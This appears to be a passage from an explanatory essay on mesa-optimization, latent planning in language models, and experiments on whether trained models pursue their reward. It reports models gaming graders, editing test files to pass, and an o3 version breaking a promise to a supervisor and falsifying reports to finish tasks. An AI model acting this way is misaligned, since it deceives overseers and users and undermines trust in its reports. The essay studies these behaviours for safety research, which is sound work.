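where λ is a small learned constant that keeps the fit stable. With many coefficients, the division becomes a set of equations, which a standard solver works through in up to 30 steps. Training determines what the layer uses as x and y, so it shapes the objective, while the programmers supply the optimizer.

The largest MesaNet, with a billion weights, predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size. It was worse at retrieving facts from a passage, scoring 42 per cent on a group of tests against the transformer's 52. When the researchers let the solver stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, the solver took about nine steps on average, with no loss in performance.

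### Fitting data and pursuing a goal

A network that fits a regression optimizes in a much narrower sense than the one behind most safety concerns. It looks for a rule that fits the numbers in its input with little error, and does not evaluate what its prediction will cause. A system with the goal of making accurate predictions might arrange to receive easier data, but a regression layer can only change its fit to the data it has. Each sequence is a new fitting problem, and the network carries over no plan from the last one. Von Oswald and colleagues accordingly describe their networks as a "toy model" of mesa-optimization.

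Even this narrow optimization can minimize the wrong error. The researchers trained networks on sequences, then gave them regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The first layer still paired every item with its successor, so it treated y₁ and x₂ as an example though they were unrelated. The later layers fitted a rule to the real and false examples together, which made the predictions worse. Ordinary least squares made similar errors on the same mixture. The fitting procedure still worked on the new task, but the error it minimized made sense only for the training sequences. Inserting a specially trained marker between the pairs reduced the problem.

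## Language models that choose a word ahead of time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, and adds one of them to the text. Yet models can write couplets whose second line makes sense and ends on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words "like a starving" lead so naturally to "rabbit" that the model seems to have chosen the rhyme before it wrote them.

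Three explanations fit the finished couplet. The model may pick "rabbit" at the start of the line and write the line to end on it. It may improvise, writing a plausible line and finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or its activity may contain information about the rhyme early on that the model doesn't use at that stage. The poem alone can't show which explanation is right, but intervening on the model's activity can help. A transformer keeps the activity it computed at each earlier token and draws on it while writing later ones, so if an early plan guides the line, changing that plan should affect the words that follow.

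### Rabbits and accountants

Researchers at Anthropic tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green", the last word of the second line changed only if they intervened at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time.

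The middle of the line changed too. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is strong evidence that Haiku planned ahead in that poem. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

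Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew on this work for a definition. A model engages in *latent planning*, which means planning without writing the plan out, if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

- it causes the model to write that word or concept, some way beyond the next token (forward planning);
- it causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning).

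A probe that can read a future word from a model's activations does not show that the model planned that word. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the task needs no plan. Forward planning alone isn't enough either, because the future word may not affect the words before it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

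Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an", but only because the word after that will be "accountant". They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 and 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B), on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was "a", the commoner article. They differed when it was "an":

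| Model size | When the answer is "an" | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 1.7B | Always predicts "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B, 8B | Improves with size | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active either way |

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that favour "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero, models became less likely to write "an" in cases where they had correctly chosen it. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely in cases where the models had failed to choose it, but multiplying random features did not.

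A feature for "accountant" might favour "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen stopped the feature from influencing other features, and its effect became much weaker. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for a second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

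### Planning a whole line

To write "an" before "accountant", a model has to plan only one word past the article, whereas a rhyme may be eight words away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models the opening lines of 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal the approaching line ending became active. Attention heads then fetched the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, and the model wrote a word with that sound. This is closer to improvising than to what Haiku did when it chose "rabbit" before starting the line.

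Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took lines written with and without this change, removed the last word, and had the altered model finish them. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both sets, so the lines written with the change had not prepared for that rhyme any better than the original ones. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, though they did sometimes prepare a short phrase, for example when a feature for "night" was active before "in the night".

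Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added a multiple of that difference to the activity at a single token of a new poem. Steering Google's Gemma 2 9B from the "wing" rhyme towards the "light" rhyme changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the same rhyme as the deleted one more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had led towards that rhyme. When they steered answers to questions towards a different noun, the article before the noun also shifted in all 23 models.

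Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism. The two studies partly differ in what they count, since a small shift towards "an" is evidence of preparation even if the model still usually gets the article wrong. A model that prepares only a little would also pass the test with the deleted words. For example, "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, even if the model chose the rhyme halfway through the line. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme matter mainly towards the end of the line.

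What a steering result means also depends on where researchers intervene. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the activity at the last word is much like replacing the word itself, so even a model that improvises would switch rhymes, because it uses that word to choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the next line.

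### Readable plans and causally active ones

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the newline, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes looking that far ahead in ordinary text did no better than guesses based on how common each word is, but in couplets they did far better. In the largest model of each of three families, probes also predicted the rhyme better from the newline than from the first word of the next line.

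To test for use, Ma and Rui took activity from a poem whose first line ends in "fear" and put it into the same poem with "fright" in that place. If the model used the information there, its next line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They did this with five pairs of poems, replacing the activity in all layers at one token:

| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the newline |
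|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The rhyme can be read from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B at the newline, but the models barely use it there. It may be present only because attention heads at the newline attend to the preceding word, without any later computation using the result. Only Gemma 3 27B has what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site at the newline. Around its thirtieth layer, influence shifts from the last word to the newline, and five attention heads carry most of the information across. But this experiment transfers a rhyming sound, so it doesn't show that Gemma had already picked a particular word.

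Jacopin looked for a plan at the newline in four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and found none. Adding a feature for the word "around" at the newline made Gemma 2 2B start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the line still ended on its usual rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Because features might not capture a plan, Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the newline with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result extends but does not refute it.

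Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model normally learns to predict each word of a human text from the real words before it. If it fails to predict "an", the real "an" still appears in its input, and the model can still learn to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own writing, the model has to continue from the words it chose earlier, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

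The same caution about readable information applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues had two models write long lists of guesses at people's heights and tried to predict later numbers from the models' activity. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation for one model and close to all of it for the other. They interpret this as planning that gets stronger as a model writes more. But a list that had settled into a regular pattern could give the same result, and they did not change the activity to test whether the later numbers would change too.

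### One target or several

Holding a rhyme in advance is planning in a weak sense. Search also requires the model to compare alternatives, and the best sign of this in the rhyme experiments is that "rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Haiku. The model may have compared how well a line could end in each word. Or it may have just activated words that rhyme with "grab it" and used the most active one, much as any language model assigns probabilities to many next words and then writes one. The rhyme studies have not traced connections through which one possible line suppresses another, as researchers did for routes in the Sokoban network.

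Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested whether models retain information about alternatives they don't use. They trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a network. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The researchers compressed the model's activity before its first answer token into a small set of codes, did the same for the paths, and measured how much the codes had in common:

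I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if knowing A doesn't help predict B. On short problems, the activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model didn't choose as with the decoy. On longer problems, the ratio was only 1.45. A second training method, which rewards predicting several tokens at once, gave ratios of 6.3 on short problems and 1.8 on longer ones.

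The models therefore seem to keep some information about a second solution, but this doesn't show that they compare the two. Both correct paths had the same length, so neither was better. A model that marked every point that lies on a route to the goal would also retain information about both paths without comparing them. The researchers also didn't alter the information about the unused path to see whether the model's choice changed.

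Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may plan further ahead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The method shows the newer Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the same couplet with "rabbit". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also use internal representations for reasoning that never appears in their output.

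Models may still be able to plan only a limited number of steps without writing them out. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) gave models path-finding problems to solve in a single forward pass, with training or examples that showed only final answers. Tiny transformers discovered strategies of up to three steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after extra training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples. Xu suggests that longer strategies may have to be taught explicitly or written out.

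### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a search in the text. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to reach Paris by Friday. The model can write down three itineraries, reject the one that arrives on Saturday, and choose the cheaper of the other two. The text contains the candidates, the evaluation and the objective, although the objective came from the user and lasts only as long as the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) considers it unlikely that models work out all of this reasoning before they start writing.

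Developers can also build the search around the model. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Tree of Thoughts, in which a system generates several possible next steps in an argument, evaluates them, keeps the most promising and repeats. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes a version in which a separate search program decides which step to explore next, while the language model proposes steps and may also score them. Like a chess engine, the whole system performs a search whether or not the network inside it does.

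A system that compares partial solutions can abandon a bad one early, but it has to judge each one before seeing how it ends. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with generating several complete solutions and then choosing among them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents could write up to four candidate plans for each task, and they wrote 3.35 on average over 15,598 attempts.

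A model that writes out alternatives may not have chosen by comparing them. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A model could likewise settle on an itinerary and then write a comparison that favours it. Researchers can test this by editing the text before the model continues, for example by raising the written price of the chosen itinerary. If the model still picks that itinerary as the cheapest, the written prices did not determine its choice.

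## Testing whether a trained model pursues its reward

Safety researchers want to know whether training gives a language model an objective that it pursues in every task, whatever its users ask for. Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The trained model may write good code because it has learned good programming habits, or because it works out what will score well and does that. As long as only good code passes the tests, both possibilities lead to the same programs. The programs can differ when a badly written test lets bad code through or when nobody is scoring the code.

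### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes an early example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. In training it was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often missed it and carried on to the end.

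Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less likely the agent was to run past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even limited variety in the coin's position could be enough to prevent the problem. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

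Moving the coin is a shifted-optimum test, and the agent's failure shows that the coin was not guiding it but reveals much less about what was. The agent might represent the end of the level as its goal and search for a way there, or it might follow the rule "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way". An agent following that rule would dodge enemies just as skilfully, so competent pursuit of the wrong target is no evidence of internal search. A level whose only route to the end starts by leading left would be more informative. An agent that always moves right would get stuck, while one that searched could find the detour. However, an agent with the extra rule "turn back at a dead end" could also find it.

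### Earning reward without seeking it

The CoinRun agent ran past the only thing that earned a reward, but other systems earn a lot of reward without trying to. Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers did not intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known agent that learned to spin in circles for points in a boat-racing game, though it had no concept of reward.

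A model can also seek reward without hacking. It may notice that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the task properly. Developers would see the behaviour they wanted, but the model would lose its reason for behaving that way if the grader were removed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A habit that happens to earn reward does not count. The model may value reward for its own sake, or it may please the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. A model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another.

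Some models write out their reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 received a request for an odd number, along with data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It decided to ignore the request and satisfy the grader. But a model can act on what it has learned about graders without mentioning them, so written reasoning is an unreliable measure of whether a model pursues its reward.

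Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because capable models may recognize the test. When a grader and users preferred different code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. In another example, a model decided to side with the users because it concluded that graders would reward that.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented articles, memos, transcripts and style guides, about 4,600 for each preference described. For example, some documents said that OpenAI's automated graders give higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while others said that users prefer the same thing written as a loop. The documents described only what graders or users like and never showed an AI model acting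 on this information, so that the models being trained would have no example to imitate.

The researchers trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy, and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that did not mention the documents. With invented numbers, the test separates three kinds of model:

| What guides the model | Comprehensions when the grader likes them and users like loops | Comprehensions when users like them and the grader likes loops | Gap |
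|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| What users want | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| What the grader rewards | 90% | 10% | +80 points |

The opposing preference is essential. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference at a time, and models guessed that the others shared it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wanted to help users could likewise follow a grader's preference as a clue to what users want, unless it had also learned that users want the opposite.

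A rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change. To compare tasks fairly, Højmark and colleagues therefore measured the gap as the log odds of a behaviour when the grader likes it minus its log odds when the grader dislikes it.

The researchers first tested the method on models whose targets they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users.

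### Early and late versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. They included the law as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

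On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against each of users, leadership and the law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four task sets also used in the earlier check, and the results were mixed on the other two.

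They then replaced programming style with honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but can finish its work only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
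|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the late version, the change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 in the early version. The documents made the late version keep its promises when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. They did not teach it to break promises, since it had done so about as often before reading them. Someone who saw only the 9 per cent figure would have thought the model fairly honest. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

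A separate check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why a model would start writing comprehensions when the grader prefers them, so these models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

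The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered two other explanations for the trend, that later versions just absorb the documents better or that they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them, and found neither adequate. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication done during a training course, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the set-up was unsuitable.

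### What a rule could still explain

Changing a belief is more informative than moving a coin. An agent that fails when the coin moves may have a fixed habit or a different goal. When only the belief changes, the programming task stays the same, so a fixed habit would produce the same code in both copies of the model. Any difference in their code must come from what they learned about the grader or its rival. The design resembles outcome devaluation experiments, in which rats learned that a food made them ill before they could work for it again.

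It also leaves a similar gap, because a model could pass by following the rule "recall what graders like and do that". To choose between single and double quotation marks, the model would only have to recall one fact, without comparing options. It would be a reward-seeker by Højmark and colleagues' definition, but not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search.

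The honesty task seems to require more, because the model has to connect breaking a promise with finishing the task, and finishing the task with reward. But the documents described similar situations and the choices the grader rewards in them, so the model could have matched the new case to a remembered one. Some of the written reasoning looks like a small search, in which the model predicts the result of one option and then chooses another. In one example, the late version considered admitting that it could not finish, predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to make the promise and break it. But the researchers picked this example because it was striking, and written reasoning does not always determine what a model does.

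In another published example, the late version recalled that graders prefer single quotation marks but did not mention that the leadership prefers double ones. If a model recalls facts about graders more easily during programming tasks, it may follow the grader's preference without having compared it with the leadership's.

A harder test would make the highest-scoring answer depend on a calculation. Suppose the documents described a grader that gives ten points for each test passed and deducts one for each line of code. A correction that passes one more test would then raise the score if it added five lines but lower it if it added 15. No single style would always score best, so the model would have to predict the length of each correction. It might still do this with a rule of thumb, but remembering what graders reward would no longer be enough.

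There is also a little evidence from inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that its internal activity distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, increasingly so as training went on. When Anthropic intervened against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The model therefore uses this representation, but the experiment does not show whether it compares several actions by the reward each would bring.

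### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such tendencies spread using George Price's equation from evolutionary theory, which Grafen also used. A model's possible answers take the place of organisms, and reinforcement takes the place of reproduction. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, and training raises the probability of two of them to 30 per cent each and lowers the others to 20 per cent each. If only the two reinforced answers mention the grader, the probability of an answer that mentions it rises from 50 to 60 per cent, whether or not mentioning it helped. If none of the answers mentions the grader, this kind of selection cannot make such mentions more common.

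Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count shows why. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts in training, spread evenly over several kinds of task. In one attempt in ten it uses a habit that suits only that kind of task. In one attempt in a thousand it reasons about the grader, which works for every kind. If both always succeed, and each success strengthens whatever produced it, the totals are:

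| Kinds of task | Successes for each special habit | Successes for reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

If reasoning about the grader were a tenth as common at the start, it would need ten times as many kinds of task to catch up. This count ignores that strengthening a strategy also makes it more frequent, which would widen any lead. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in a more developed toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at first. Hubinger and colleagues' older toy model also favours a general procedure when there are many situations to handle.

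Variety did make the agent better behaved in CoinRun. Moving the coin in training meant that an agent heading for the end of the level instead of the coin lost reward, so training could correct it. But adding new kinds of task doesn't penalize a competent reward-seeker, because it does whatever earns reward in each of them.

But a model that tries to do what its developers want also has a strategy that works everywhere, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes. If a grader sometimes rewards code that merely looks correct, a reward-seeking model earns more reward than one that tries to write correct code, and training pushes towards reward-seeking. Varied training with accurate graders might therefore be much safer than the count suggests, although accurate grading is hardest for the tasks that people find hardest to check.

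Such a model might also be pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take a wider family of similar motivations seriously, and that these motivations carry different risks. The experiment on o3 cannot distinguish a model that wants reward from one that pleases graders to serve some later goal. Researchers who focus on internal optimizers worry most about that later goal.

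### Does the danger depend on an internal optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues focus on optimizers because one with the wrong objective could find new ways to pursue it in unfamiliar situations, or hide that objective until its developers could no longer correct it. A heuristic used outside its usual conditions is more likely to behave incompetently. The concern about optimizers is partly about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, writing as evhub, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

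The reply is that harmful behaviour can be competent without any search. An agent that always runs right can cross a level full of enemies and leave the coin behind, and the spinning boat collected its points without any concept of reward. A language model that follows the rule "do what graders like" could break a promise, falsify a report and pass an honesty test without comparing plans. Demski makes the same point about controllers such as heat-seeking missiles, which steer by fixed formulas. If large networks mostly mix shortcuts with brief comparisons, a safety case that applies only to clear optimizers might cover very few of them.

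The reply works against anyone who would call a system safe because it contains no search. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for search, because the mechanism affects what happens when developers try to fix a problem. Suppose a model has been passing its tests by marking the difficult ones to be skipped, and the developers disable the skip marker. If the model had only a habit, it will now hand in code that fails, and they will notice. If it works out how to pass, it may edit the test file instead, or find a way they have not thought of. A large store of habits could include several such tricks, so one new trick would prove little. Developers would learn more by closing a series of loopholes, including some that cannot have existed in training, and watching the model's first attempt after each.
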